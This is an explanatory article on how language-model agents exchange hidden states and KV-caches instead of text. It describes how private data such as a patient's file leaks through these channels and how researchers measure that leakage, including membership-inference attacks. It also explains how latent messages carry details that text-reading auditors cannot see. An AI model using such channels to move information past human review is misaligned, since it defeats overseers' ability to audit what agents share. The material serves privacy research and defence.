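# Latent Communication Between Language-Model Agents: How Shared KV-Caches and Hidden States Leak Information, and How the Leakage Is Measured

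## Tokens, hidden states and KV-caches

In latent communication, one language-model agent sends another the internal numerical states its model computed while processing its input, and the second agent's model continues from those states. An agent here is a language model with a role, some inputs of its own and a part in a larger task. For example, one agent might look up a customer's account and another might draft the reply. Agents normally pass each other text, but in the last few years researchers have also built systems that use latent communication. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares eighteen such designs that had appeared by mid-July 2026.

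Agents can save computation by sending each other a model's internal numbers instead of text. With text, the sending model has to generate words one piece at a time, and the receiving model has to process them all over again. A short message may also leave out detail that the sender's model had already worked out. But people can't read the numbers. The sending model stores them as it runs and computes them from everything in its input, including the private parts, so information from a private file can end up in a message that contains no words.

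### One sentence through a transformer

Suppose a hospital runs an agent that handles patient files, and its prompt (the text its model receives) includes the words "Ana Ruiz takes lithium". The agent runs on Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. It is a good running example because its dimensions are public and both *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) and *LatentDx* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) measured leakage on it.

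The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Qwen3-4B's vocabulary has 151,936 entries. A text might be split into five tokens, "Ana", "Ru", "iz", "takes" and "lithium". At this stage, each token is only its entry number in the list. The model then looks up each number in a table to get the token's embedding, a vector of 2,560 numbers. The lookup ignores context, so "takes" has the same embedding in a medical file as in a chess manual.

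After the lookup, the vectors pass through 36 layers in sequence. Qwen3-4B is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and each layer updates the vector at each position in two steps. An attention step mixes in information from other positions, then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state, so five tokens and 36 layers give 180 hidden states of 2,560 numbers each. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

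A hidden state depends on context, unlike an embedding. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". "It" refers to the chicken, but if "tired" were changed to "wide", "it" would refer to the road. A left-to-right model processes "it" before the last word, so a useful hidden state at that position carries information about both nouns.

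The left-to-right order matters for privacy because attention at each position draws only on that position and earlier ones. The hidden states at "Ana" therefore contain nothing about lithium at any layer. Those at "lithium" can contain information from the whole sentence, as can those at a token three paragraphs later.

### Keys, values and why the model keeps them

Inside the attention step, the model multiplies the vector $\mathbf{x}$ at each position by three fixed weight matrices:

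$$\mathbf{q}_i = \mathbf{x}_i W^Q, \qquad \mathbf{k}_j = \mathbf{x}_j W^K, \qquad \mathbf{v}_j = \mathbf{x}_j W^V .$$

These are the query, the key and the value. To update position $i$, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position $j \le i$, divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ (where $d_k$ is the length of a key), and turns the results into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$, which the model multiplies by one more matrix. An earlier token's key therefore determines how much of its value enters the output. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel with separate matrices. Qwen3-4B also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which is how attention takes word order into account.

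To generate each token after "lithium", the model needs the keys and values of all earlier positions in every layer. Later tokens don't affect these keys and values, so the software can compute them once and store them in the KV-cache. The cache fills in a single pass over the prompt (the prefill phase), then grows by one position for each generated token (the decode phase). Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole prompt for every token of the answer.

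So the cache saves work but adds nothing to what the model can compute. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most probable token, and the outputs matched exactly. They also recomputed the keys and values from the hidden states, and these matched the originals bit for bit. The one exception was in layers with sliding-window attention, where recomputing the keys also requires the token's position inside the window. Qasim and colleagues present the result as a proof that the cache is redundant. The result follows more or less directly from the equations above, but the tests confirm that it also holds in real software.

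This is also why a second copy of the model can continue where the original stopped. The next step of generation needs only the weights, the cache and the newest token, not the text of the prompt. The second copy already has the same weights, so with the cache it can, in Liu's description, resume generation as if it had processed the sender's context itself. Two agents can therefore transfer a cache directly if they share a backbone (the underlying model on which an agent runs). If their backbones differ, the transfer fails unless somebody trains a converter, because the models have different weight matrices and often different numbers of layers, and neither can use the other's keys.

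### Three agents and a private file

Ana Ruiz asks the hospital's chat service whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. Three agents handle the question, all running Qwen3-4B. The records agent has her file, the pharmacy agent has a reference on drug interactions, and the desk agent writes the reply. Ana takes lithium, and ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood, so the reply should advise her against ibuprofen. The desk agent can write that reply from one fact, "no ibuprofen", without her diagnosis, dose or address.

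If the agents communicate in text, the records agent can write "current medication: lithium" and leave out the rest, and an auditor can check that it did. If the records agent sends its cache unaltered, the message contains keys and values for every position in the prompt, including the positions that hold the address and diagnosis. An unaltered cache of the whole prompt is a raw cache. The agent that transmits a state is the sender, and the agent that continues from it is the receiver.

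Who receives what depends on how the designer connects the agents. Asif and colleagues tested three arrangements, and the hospital's agents could take any of them:

```
chain       records → pharmacy → desk
hierarchy   records → desk ← pharmacy
graph       records → pharmacy → desk,  and also  records → desk
```

In their chains of three or four agents, one agent encodes the input, the next does the main reasoning and the last produces the output. With four, an extra agent refines the intermediate result before the end. In their hierarchies several agents work in parallel on different parts of the input and an aggregator combines what they send. The graph has five agents: two sources, two intermediates that receive from more than one place, and a final collector. The system that Wang and colleagues built for diagnosing rare diseases is a hierarchy. In its standard setup three hospital agents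 each retrieve a similar past case from a private database, and a host agent takes their messages and names the disease. (The hospitals are simulated. Wang and colleagues divided up a pool of public case records.)

A chain may not be safer for Ana Ruiz than a graph, even though the desk agent in a chain receives nothing directly from the records agent. The pharmacy agent's model computes its own keys and values while the file is in its cache, and attention mixes material from the file into them. If the pharmacy agent then removes the file's positions and forwards only its own, those can still carry some of that material to the desk agent.

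*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that later positions retain some information from earlier records even after the model loses access to those records. The study was about memory rather than privacy, and it tested single models, not agents. Each of its 600 test histories stated some facts and later updated one or more of them. In one example, a comic-book character's creator is first a man who works for Dark Horse Comics and is later changed to a man who works for Pixar. The researchers blocked all access to the positions of the outdated records, then asked about the earlier facts, such as who employed the original creator. Qwen3-4B still answered 74% of these questions correctly. When they recomputed everything from the first blocked record onward, so that later positions could not draw on the blocked records, its accuracy fell to 32.7%. Across three models,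 the drop was between 20 and 41 percentage points.

In 520 of the 600 cases, the answer itself ("Dark Horse Comics") was still somewhere in the visible text, and nearly all of the net loss came from those cases. So the later positions mostly preserved the link that picks out the right name, rather than the wording of the record. But a hospital would still want a link between a person and a diagnosis removed.

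### How large a cache is, and how much it can hold

The size of a KV-cache is a matter of multiplication. The configuration file that Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, publishes for Qwen3-4B gives 36 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the same layers and heads. (There are 32 query heads, but they share the 8 sets of keys and values, four to a set.) With one key and one value for each head, a single token takes up

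$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 = 73{,}728 \text{ numbers},$$

and at 16 bits per number that comes to 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kB. The head size needs care. Dividing the 2,560 numbers of a hidden state by the 32 query heads gives 80, and a cache that is much too small; the configuration file sets the head size separately, at 128.

Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 151,936 takes only $\log_2 151{,}936 \approx 17.2$ bits, a little over two bytes, so the cache is nearly 70,000 times larger per token. The prompts that Wang and colleagues gave their hospital agents averaged 162.4 tokens on Qwen3-4B. They report a raw cache of 23.95 MB for a prompt of that length, which matches the cache size per token multiplied by the number of tokens.

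| What represents the text (Qwen3-4B) | Per token | Average hospital prompt (162.4 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 17.2 bits | about 350 bytes |
| Hidden states from one layer | 5,120 bytes | 0.83 MB |
| KV-cache, all layers | 147,456 bytes | 23.95 MB |

These figures are specific to this model. MediPhi, a medical model with slightly fewer parameters, needed 74.44 MB for an average prompt of 189.3 tokens, more than two and a half times as much per token. According to Qwen, only one in four layers of the newer Qwen3.5-4B uses ordinary attention. The others use a variant that keeps a running state of fixed size, so the per-token figure above does not apply.

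Although the cache is 70,000 times the size of the text, it holds no more information, because the model computes it from the tokens by a fixed procedure. The same prompt always gives the same cache, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Anyone who has the weights and the 350 bytes of token numbers can regenerate all 24 MB. There are at most $V^T$ different prompts of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ entries, so there are at most $V^T$ different caches, and a cache can carry at most $T \log_2 V$ bits about the prompt. For the average hospital prompt, that is roughly 2,800 bits. The real figure is lower, since most strings of tokens are gibberish that no hospital would enter.

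The literature on latent communication sometimes confuses how much a hidden state can hold with how much it conveys. Liu compares about 15 bits for a token with some 40,000 for a single hidden state and concludes that latent messages have higher information density, but the 40,000 is the hidden state's capacity. The comparison still has some merit, because the hidden state at the last position can reflect hundreds of earlier tokens, while a single sampled token can convey at most 17 bits. Liu also grants that a message of many tokens can hold more.

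The limit does not protect privacy, because it allows the cache to carry the whole prompt. The important comparison for Ana Ruiz is between what the records agent could have written and what its cache may contain. A three-token message conveys at most 52 bits. The cache of a 162-token file can carry everything in the file, and it spreads that content over 36 layers and all later positions, so there is no obvious part of the cache to remove.

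### Who is trying to learn what

Whether anyone can recover the file from those numbers depends on who has them. An observer is anyone who obtains the transmitted state and tries to learn the sender's private input from it. This may be an intruder on the network, someone with access to a log, or the receiver, which has the state by design. Asif and colleagues assume an observer who can collect the messages on one connection or on all of them. Wang and colleagues' observer only listens to the traffic between hospitals and has the models' weights but no access to the databases.

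The sensitive input is the part of the sender's input that should not be recoverable from what it sends. Asif and colleagues write an agent's input as two separate symbols, $x_i$ for the task and $s_i$ for the private material, but in practice the two often overlap. The fact that Ana Ruiz takes lithium is private, but it is also the reason for the correct answer. In the hospital study, the disease name in a retrieved case is one of the secrets the attacks try to recover, and it is also the best clue the host agent gets.

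A sender that removes everything private from the state it transmits may also remove information the agents need for their task. An evaluation therefore has to measure both how much more an observer learns about the sensitive input with the transmitted state than without it, and how much worse the agents do their task when the sender withholds part of that state.

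## How agents send internal states instead of text

The simplest way for the hospital to protect Ana Ruiz's file is to have its agents send each other text instead of internal states. The agents would lose whatever benefit they get from sharing internal states, which varies a good deal across research systems. Some of these systems send a few vectors that the model produced while composing a message, and others send the cache of the entire prompt.

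### The case against text

A written message contains the tokens the model chose but not the probabilities it computed for the alternatives. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) give an example in which Llama 2 70B wrote a "9" in a calculation where the right digit was "6". The model had also given some probability to the 6, but a second model reading the text gets only the 9.

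Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, argue that even the full set of probabilities leaves out too much. They cite earlier findings that by about halfway through its layers, a model has added known facts about the people and places named in the prompt to its internal state, and that the later layers keep only what helps predict the next word.

The other complaint about text is that it is slow, mostly because of the time spent writing it. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed one small model as it wrote an 80-token analysis for another. Writing took 1,312 of the exchange's 1,596 milliseconds. The receiver needed 32 milliseconds to read the question with the analysis attached, against 27 for the question alone. Rereading becomes slow only with long documents. In *Swarm Telepathy*, Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues (2026) found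 that Llama 3 8B took 53 milliseconds to process about a thousand tokens and nearly 8 seconds to process 64,000.

Liu points out that sending a state is worthwhile only if it saves more time than the agents spend setting up the transfer, moving the data, converting the state for the receiver and inserting it. The average hospital cache of 23.95 MB takes about 190 milliseconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link. Llama 3 8B, which is larger than Qwen3-4B, reads 256 tokens in 32 milliseconds, so if the desk agent needs the file itself, sending the text would be faster. A cache saves time when it replaces a message that the sender would otherwise have to write. In tests by Alabdulkareem and colleagues, Qwen3-4B took roughly 30 milliseconds to write each token.

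### Averaged embeddings

CIPHER, the method Pham and colleagues proposed, stays close to ordinary text. The model still composes its message one step at a time, but it outputs an average of token embeddings where it would normally pick a token. If $p_i^{(t)}$ is the probability of token $i$ at step $t$ and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is that token's embedding, the output is

$$\bar{\mathbf{e}}^{(t)} = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i^{(t)}\,\mathbf{e}_i, \qquad p^{(t)} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{z}^{(t)}}{T}\right).$$

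$\mathbf{z}^{(t)}$ holds the model's raw scores for the $V$ tokens, and softmax turns them into probabilities. If "9" has probability 0.6 and "6" has probability 0.4, the output is $0.6\,\mathbf{e}_9 + 0.4\,\mathbf{e}_6$. The temperature $T$ controls how even the probabilities are. Near zero, the top token gets all the weight and the output is the same as ordinary text. At very high temperatures, every token gets equal weight and the average is useless.

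The model takes each averaged embedding as its next input and stops when the token nearest to its output is the end-of-text token. The other model receives the same vectors, appended to the embeddings of the question. Neither model needs further training, because an average of embeddings lies among the vectors the model was trained on. Both models must use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), but their embedding tables may differ.

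Pham and colleagues tested this in debates, in which models answer a question, exchange answers and revise them. They compared it with the same debates in text, tuning the temperatures for both versions. They report gains of 0.5 to 5.0% across five reasoning tests, but it is unclear from their abstract whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Three of the five test sets had 200 questions each, so a gain of half a percentage point on one of them would mean one more correct answer.

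CIPHER doesn't save time, as Ramesh and Li point out, because the sender produces as many vectors as it would have produced tokens. But it has two advantages for the hospital. An auditor with the embedding table can read an approximate version of the message by looking up the token nearest to each vector. The sender also transmits only what it composes, so the vectors for Ana Ruiz's address stay in the sender unless it starts to write the address out.

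### Hidden states

Ramesh and Li send one vector from model A to model B. Model A processes its prompt up to layer $k$, and the software takes the hidden state at the last token. Model B processes its own prompt up to layer $j$, where the software replaces the hidden state at B's last token with A's. B then runs its remaining layers and writes an answer. Adding or averaging the two hidden states also worked, but usually less well. After trying every pair of layers from 1 to 30 on two simple games, Ramesh and Li chose layer 26 for both models.

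In one game, A's prompt places a person at a landmark ("Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens") and B has to name the country the person is in. The table gives the share of correct answers over 100 such prompts.

| What B receives | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from A | 0% | 2% |
| A message in text | 69% | 77% |
| A's hidden state at one position | 78% | 83% |
| A's whole prompt | 84% | 86% |

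As Ramesh and Li say, this is a success for communication, but it is also a small demonstration of leakage. A never wrote down where Alice was, yet on the larger model B worked out the country in 83% of cases using 4,096 numbers from a single position.

Their headline figure comes from a different experiment, in which a 3-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model both read the same question. They report an improvement of up to 27.0% over text debate, using less than a quarter of the computation. The 27.0% is a relative gain on a logic test, where accuracy rose from 37% with text debate to 47% with activation transfer. The larger model scored 42% on its own, so text debate had made it worse. Text debate did better on grade-school mathematics, 75% to 64%. Activation transfer did better on 48 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad exam for language models.

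These results needed no training, even between models from different families. Ramesh and Li also fitted a matrix on 3,072 sentences of web text to convert A's vectors into B's format, which improved results on some tests and worsened them on others.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Interlat, which sends a longer sequence. The sender writes a plan for a task, and the system keeps the last-layer hidden state for each token of the plan. These vectors pass through a small trained adapter and enter the receiver's input between two marker tokens, where token embeddings would normally go.

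A last-layer hidden state doesn't resemble an embedding, so the receiver has to learn to use it. Du and colleagues trained the receiver to do the task, to respond differently when the message came from another task, and to stay close to the answers it would give after reading the plan as text. They started training with messages that mixed hidden states with ordinary token embeddings. Each of these steps helped. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the full system completed 70.5% of familiar tasks. It completed 33% without the mixed messages and 4% without the adapter.

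The fairest baseline is a receiver that Du and colleagues fine-tuned on the same plans in text. It completed 67.1% of the familiar tasks, compared with 70.5% for Interlat. On unfamiliar tasks, it completed 64.9% and Interlat completed 65.4%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, text plans did better overall (38.4% against 36.9%), although Interlat was slightly ahead at the hardest level. Interlat's receiver used the content of the messages. When it received a message from the wrong task, its success rate fell to 61.4%, about the same as with no message.

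Du and colleagues also report that the sender produces its message up to 24 times faster when it generates eight vectors directly instead of a full plan of more than 400. This figure covers only the time to produce the message, not the time to finish the task. With eight-vector messages from a sender trained to generate them well, the receiver completed 66.4% of familiar tasks and 60.5% of unfamiliar ones. With no message, it completed about 62% of the unfamiliar tasks.

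### Handing over the cache

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a training-free method for agents that share a backbone. The agents work through a question as follows.

1. The first agent's model processes its prompt, which contains the question and the instructions for its role, and fills its KV-cache in the usual way.
2. The model then takes a number of latent steps. In each one it takes the last-layer hidden state at the final position, converts it into an input vector and processes it as if it were the next token. No text comes out, but the cache grows by one position per step.
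3. The software copies the keys and values from every layer, for the prompt and the latent steps alike, and puts them in front of the second agent's cache.
4. The second agent takes latent steps of its own with all of this available to its attention, then passes on its cache. Only the last agent writes text.

The conversion in the second step uses a fixed matrix,

$$W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger}\, W_{\text{in}},$$

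where $W_{\text{in}}$ is the embedding table, $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix that turns a final hidden state into token scores, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. The software computes $W_a$ once from the model's weights. Zou and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of latent steps up to about 40 to 80, then levelled off or fell.

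If the hospital used LatentMAS, the records agent would send 202 positions, or about 30 MB, for an average prompt and 40 latent steps. Four-fifths of those positions would be the prompt's raw cache, followed by the latent steps. Zou and colleagues describe the transfer as lossless and prove that the receiver produces the same output as if it had processed its predecessor's output directly. The transfer is also lossless for an observer who has the same model.

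In the reported results, LatentMAS improved accuracy over a single agent by an average of 14.6% when the agents worked in a chain, and by 13.3% when several specialists reported to one summarizer. The gains over teams that exchanged text were 2.8% and 4.6%. These percentages appear to be relative. Averaging the published results for the chain gives a gain of about 7.7 percentage points over a single agent and 1.5 over a text team. So most of the gain over a single agent came from using a team, not from replacing text with internal states. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Qwen3-4B scored 47.7% alone, 65.3% in a text team and 66.3% in a latent one.

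The reductions in time and tokens are more impressive than the accuracy. Latent teams finished about four times faster than text teams and generated 71% to 84% fewer tokens. Zou and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much text is needed to express the latent steps, and conclude from it that latent steps can be up to 235.7 times more efficient than text on Qwen3-4B. That figure is based on how much a hidden state could hold, and the measured gains are much smaller.

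KVComm, another training-free method for agents that run the same model, sends the keys and values from selected layers only, and the receiver adds them to the front of its own cache in the same layers. Liu says the selection concentrates on the layers that hold the most relevant information. Each layer of Qwen3-4B's cache takes up 4,096 bytes per token, so sending 12 of the 36 layers would reduce the average hospital message from 24 MB to 8 MB while still including every position in the file.

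### Caches for a different model

Fu and colleagues built a converter, called Cache-to-Cache, for agents that run different models. Both models first read the same text $X$. For each layer $n$ of the receiver, a small trained network $\mathcal{F}_n$ takes the receiver's cache $C_n(X)$ and the sender's cache from a matching layer, $C^{S}_{G(n)}(X)$, and the software adds its output to the receiver's own cache:

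$$C^{F}_n = C_n(X) + \mathcal{F}_n\!\left(C_n(X),\; C^{S}_{G(n)}(X)\right).$$

The network works in three parts:

- **Projection** joins the two caches and mixes them into a form that fits the receiver.
- **Weighting** adjusts the strength of the result for each attention head, depending on the input.
- **A gate** for each layer learns whether to let the result in at all.

The software pairs the two models' layers in order, starting with the last layer of each. If the tokenizers split the text differently, the software pairs each of the receiver's tokens with the sender's token that covers most of the same characters. Training changes only the network and uses 500,000 examples from a general instruction dataset.

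Fu and colleagues found that the receiver needed to keep its own cache. When they replaced it with a projection of the sender's cache, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the projection to the receiver's cache instead raised accuracy to 44.9%, and the gates raised it to 48.0%.

The comparison with text used a small receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, and three senders. Cache-to-Cache beat text by 5.36, 4.15 and 3.06 percentage points, which the abstract gives as "approximately 3.1–5.4%". The speed-ups were 3.46, 1.51 and 14.41 times. The abstract's average of 2.5 matches the mean of the first two. Leaving out the third seems fair, because that sender often ignored its instructions and wrote very long messages.

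The accuracy comparison is less fair, because the cache converter was trained on half a million examples and the text exchange had no training. To help separate the effect of training from that of a second model, Fu and colleagues ran a further test. The receiver averaged 41.5% when they fine-tuned it alone on the same data, 46.4% when they trained a converter between two copies of it, and 48.0% when the sender was a different model. So only about 1.6 points came from having a second model with different knowledge.

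In another of their experiments, the model read some worked examples followed by a question, and the software then deleted the cache for the examples. Accuracy was 58.4% without examples, 63.4% with them, and 62.3% after their cache was deleted. As in Zhou and colleagues' study of outdated records, later positions kept much of the benefit of the deleted text.

Fu and colleagues suggest that agents might one day use cache segments to improve privacy, because they could communicate without explicit text. They didn't test this, and sending no text doesn't protect against an observer who can turn a cache back into text. Their current design also assumes that both models have read the same input, so to use it the hospital would have to give the desk agent Ana Ruiz's whole file.

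### Receivers that have not read the text

Agents usually need to communicate because one of them has read something the other hasn't. In *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026), Dery and colleagues at Google DeepMind transfer caches between models of different sizes. According to the comparison by Alabdulkareem and colleagues, the receiver does not have to process the text, but both models must belong to the same family.

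*Latent Cache Flow* describes a converter that translates and compresses keys and values together and sends a summary of the information that is new to the receiver. When both models had the same text, a 13 MB version could be more accurate than a 956 MB Cache-to-Cache converter. When they had different texts, it was 23% more accurate than written messages and 8.5 times faster. These results are from early experiments, and the abstract doesn't specify whether the 23% is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points.

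Alabdulkareem and colleagues went further by building a converter that works across model families and lets the receiver skip processing the text. The converter is a transformer with about 300 million parameters. It takes the document's tokens, as split by the receiver's tokenizer, looks up information in the sender's cache, and outputs keys and values for every layer of the receiver. The researchers trained it first to imitate the cache the receiver would have computed, then to make the receiver answer correctly. Training took less than a day on one GPU.

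The abstract reports 40% higher accuracy than text, at four times the speed. The 40% is a relative gain. Across three pairs of models and seven reading tests, the average score was about 41 with text and about 59 with the cache, a difference of 17 points. In the text baseline, the sender summarized a document in about a hundred words without knowing what the receiver would be asked, and questions about details are hard to answer from such a short summary. A second method compressed the converted cache to as many positions as the summary had tokens. It still scored higher than text, but each cache position holds far more data than a token.

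The advantage mostly disappears when the comparison is with the full text. In ten pairs of models, with no compression, the receiver's average score from the converted cache was 92% to 143% of its score from reading the text. The receiver did better with the cache than with the text mainly when the sender was the larger model.

In the most important experiment for privacy, Alabdulkareem and colleagues showed an image to a model and had it write a short caption. They converted only the caption's part of the cache, leaving out the image positions, and gave it to a text-only model. That model then answered questions about the image.

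| Sender and receiver | From the caption as text | From the caption's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B to Granite 3.3 8B | 21.1% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3 8B | 13.3% | 39.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B to Qwen3-4B | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The sender had computed the caption's keys and values with the image in its context, and these keys and values carried details that the caption left out. The hospital could have the same problem if the records agent writes "current medication: lithium" and sends only the cache for those words. An auditor who reads the words will find nothing wrong, but the cache may also carry information from other parts of the file.

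The converter still needs the document's tokens as well as the sender's cache. The text can stay with the sender if the converter runs there, but if it runs on the receiver's side, the sender has to transmit the text too, which removes any privacy benefit. Each ordered pair of models needs its own converter, so a pool of six models would need thirty.

*Vision Wormhole* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that growth by sending messages through the image input that some models have. Each model gets one trained encoder and decoder, and linear maps connect them all to a shared format. The sender takes latent steps, its encoder compresses them into a message of fixed size, and the receiver processes the message as if it were an image. Averaged over nine tests and six teams, accuracy was 6.0 percentage points higher than with text, and the teams ran 1.69 times faster.

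### The designs compared

| Design | Carrier | What the sender transmits | Which models can use it | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER, Pham and colleagues | Embeddings | One averaged embedding per step of the message | Same tokenizer | None |
| Activation transfer, Ramesh and Li | Hidden state | One vector, from the last token of the prompt | Same or different models with similar hidden states | None, or one matrix per pair |
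| Interlat, Du and colleagues | Hidden states | One last-layer vector per token of a plan, or as few as eight | Same or different families | Receiver and adapter; also the sender for short messages |
| Vision Wormhole, Liu and colleagues | Hidden states | A fixed-size encoding of the latent steps | Models that accept images | One encoder and decoder per model |
| LatentMAS, Zou and colleagues | KV-cache | All layers, for the whole prompt and the latent steps | Same model | None |
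| KVComm, as described by Liu | KV-cache | Selected layers | Same model | None |
| Cache-to-Cache, Fu and colleagues | KV-cache | The cache of a text that both models have read | Different models | One converter per pair |
| *Latent Cache Flow* | KV-cache | A compressed summary of what is new to the receiver | Different texts | A small converter |
| Swarm Telepathy, Alabdulkareem and colleagues | KV-cache | A converted cache, usually compressed | Different families | One converter per ordered pair |

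All of these results come from research code and benchmark tests, and none of the papers documents a deployed product using its method. One obstacle to deployment is that the software has to read and write a model's internal states, and Du and colleagues note that closed models available only through an API may not expose them. A company that runs its own models doesn't have that obstacle and could use latent communication internally without publishing anything about it.

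## What private information the states carry and who could read it

A raw cache has an entry for every position in the prompt, including those unrelated to the question, so sharing it can expose several kinds of information that the sender would have no reason to include in a text message.

### Six kinds of information

Asif and colleagues say that other agents and outsiders should not be able to recover information such as a user's context, retrieved documents and an agent's intermediate outputs. A state can also expose the instructions the operator gave the agent, the agent's role, and the contents of the database it searched.

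| What an observer could learn | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|
| The user's text | Ana mentions that she hurt her back moving out of her husband's house |
| Retrieved documents | Her file gives her diagnosis, lithium dose and address |
| System instructions | A rule tells the records agent to flag patients with unpaid bills |
| Intermediate conclusions | The model infers from a late refill that Ana has probably stopped taking lithium |
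| The sender's role | The state came from the psychiatry department's records agent |
| Database membership | A particular patient's case is in the hospital's database |

A raw cache directly carries the user's text, the retrieved documents and the system instructions, because they are all part of the prompt. *Agent Primitives* (2026), which describes reusable building blocks for teams of agents that communicate through latent states, defines the transmitted cache as a representation of the sender's complete sequence, including the system prompt and the user's query.

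While processing the file, the model may compute intermediate conclusions that don't appear in the prompt, and these can be stored in the hidden states, keys and values of later positions. In Ramesh and Li's landmark game, for example, the prompt named the Acropolis, and the receiver identified the country from a single hidden state.

A transmitted state can reveal whether a particular case is in an agent's database. In the hospital study by Wang and colleagues, each hospital agent searches only its own database, so any case in its prompt must come from there. An observer who already knows the details of a case can therefore test whether a hospital holds it. Wang and colleagues trained an attack to do this. With raw caches from Qwen3-4B, it detected 99% of the cases in the database while wrongly flagging 1% of those that were not. Without a transmitted state, it detected almost none. Membership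 reveals where someone has been treated, and if the database belongs to a psychiatric clinic, that alone suggests a diagnosis.

### Recognizing the task and the role

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examined what hidden states reveal about the agents that produce them. It studied a system of four agents that pass hidden states directly to each other, testing it on mathematical reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and code generation.

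A linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, could tell the three kinds of task apart nearly every time. Hidden states alone also revealed the agents' roles with near-perfect accuracy.

Tasks and roles are easier to identify than a name or an address. A mathematics problem and a programming exercise differ in almost every token. Roles can be just as easy to tell apart, because latent systems often give each one its own instructions. In LatentMAS, for example, Zou and colleagues give separate prompts to a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Near-perfect accuracy on tasks and roles therefore means that an observer could probably sort intercepted states by sender and subject to decide which ones to attack, but it doesn't establish that the observer could read Ana's file. In some systems the role itself is sensitive, since a state from an oncology agent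 suggests that the patient may have cancer.

The workshop analysis also found information about whether an answer was correct, with the most in the middle layers of the network. Single agents had just as much, so the signal comes from the underlying model and not from the collaboration. It still matters for privacy, because a hidden state may reveal how reliable a conclusion is as well as the conclusion itself.

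The four agents' states were also highly redundant with one another, even though the agents had distinct roles. The analysis did not test whether this holds for private details. If it does, protecting the records agent's state would do little good, because the pharmacy agent's state would carry much of the same information.

### How material builds up along a chain

In many latent systems, each agent adds to the cache it received and passes on the whole thing. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the memory that agent $i$ passes on as

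$$\mathcal{M}_i = \mathcal{M}_{i-1} \oplus \mathcal{M}_{i,\text{prefill}} \oplus \mathcal{M}_{i,\text{reasoning}},$$

where $\mathcal{M}_{i-1}$ is the memory the agent inherited, $\mathcal{M}_{i,\text{prefill}}$ comes from its own prompt, $\mathcal{M}_{i,\text{reasoning}}$ comes from its latent steps, and $\oplus$ joins them end to end. The first agent inherits nothing. *SkillMem* (2026), which builds on LatentMAS, describes the cache in the same way, as the context from earlier agents together with the states the current agent has added.

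Suppose the hospital arranges its agents in a chain from records to pharmacy to desk. Each prompt has the average 162 tokens, and each agent takes 40 latent steps. The records agent sends 202 positions to the pharmacy agent, which adds 202 of its own and sends all 404, or about 60 MB, to the desk agent. Half of the positions the desk agent receives are the records agent's original cache. In a text chain, the pharmacy agent would probably send the desk agent a sentence about ibuprofen, without Ana's file.

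This also affects how much an observer gains from watching more than one connection. Asif and colleagues note that details too faint to recover from one message may become recoverable when someone combines several. In a chain that forwards everything, the last connection already carries what the earlier ones carried, so an observer needs to watch only that one.

Caches can also build up over time. *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026) describes a system for small devices that saves an agent's cache after one phase of a task, such as a negotiation or an interrogation, and loads it for the next, so the agent extends the old cache instead of recomputing it. If the hospital did this, a cache sent on Thursday could still contain what Ana wrote on Monday.

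### Who could read the states

Of the possible observers, a receiver that should have only part of the input can read the rest most easily. The desk agent needs one fact about Ana, but if it receives a raw cache, its model can continue as if it had read her whole file. It has the complete state, its own instructions and its conversation with the user, and it may run the same model that produced the state. Someone chatting with the desk agent could try to get Ana's address by asking for it.

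Leakage matters even when the receiver isn't hostile. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for leaks between agents, distinguishes confidentiality, which keeps outsiders away from data, from data minimization, which limits what trusted insiders receive. Pairs of experts judged which private fields each task required. The median scenario had 29 private fields, and the agents needed three of them. If a prompt contained all 29, sharing its raw cache would pass every one to the receiver.

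The receiver may also be working for someone else. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests systems in which several people share the same agents, and information can cross between users through agents' messages or shared memory.

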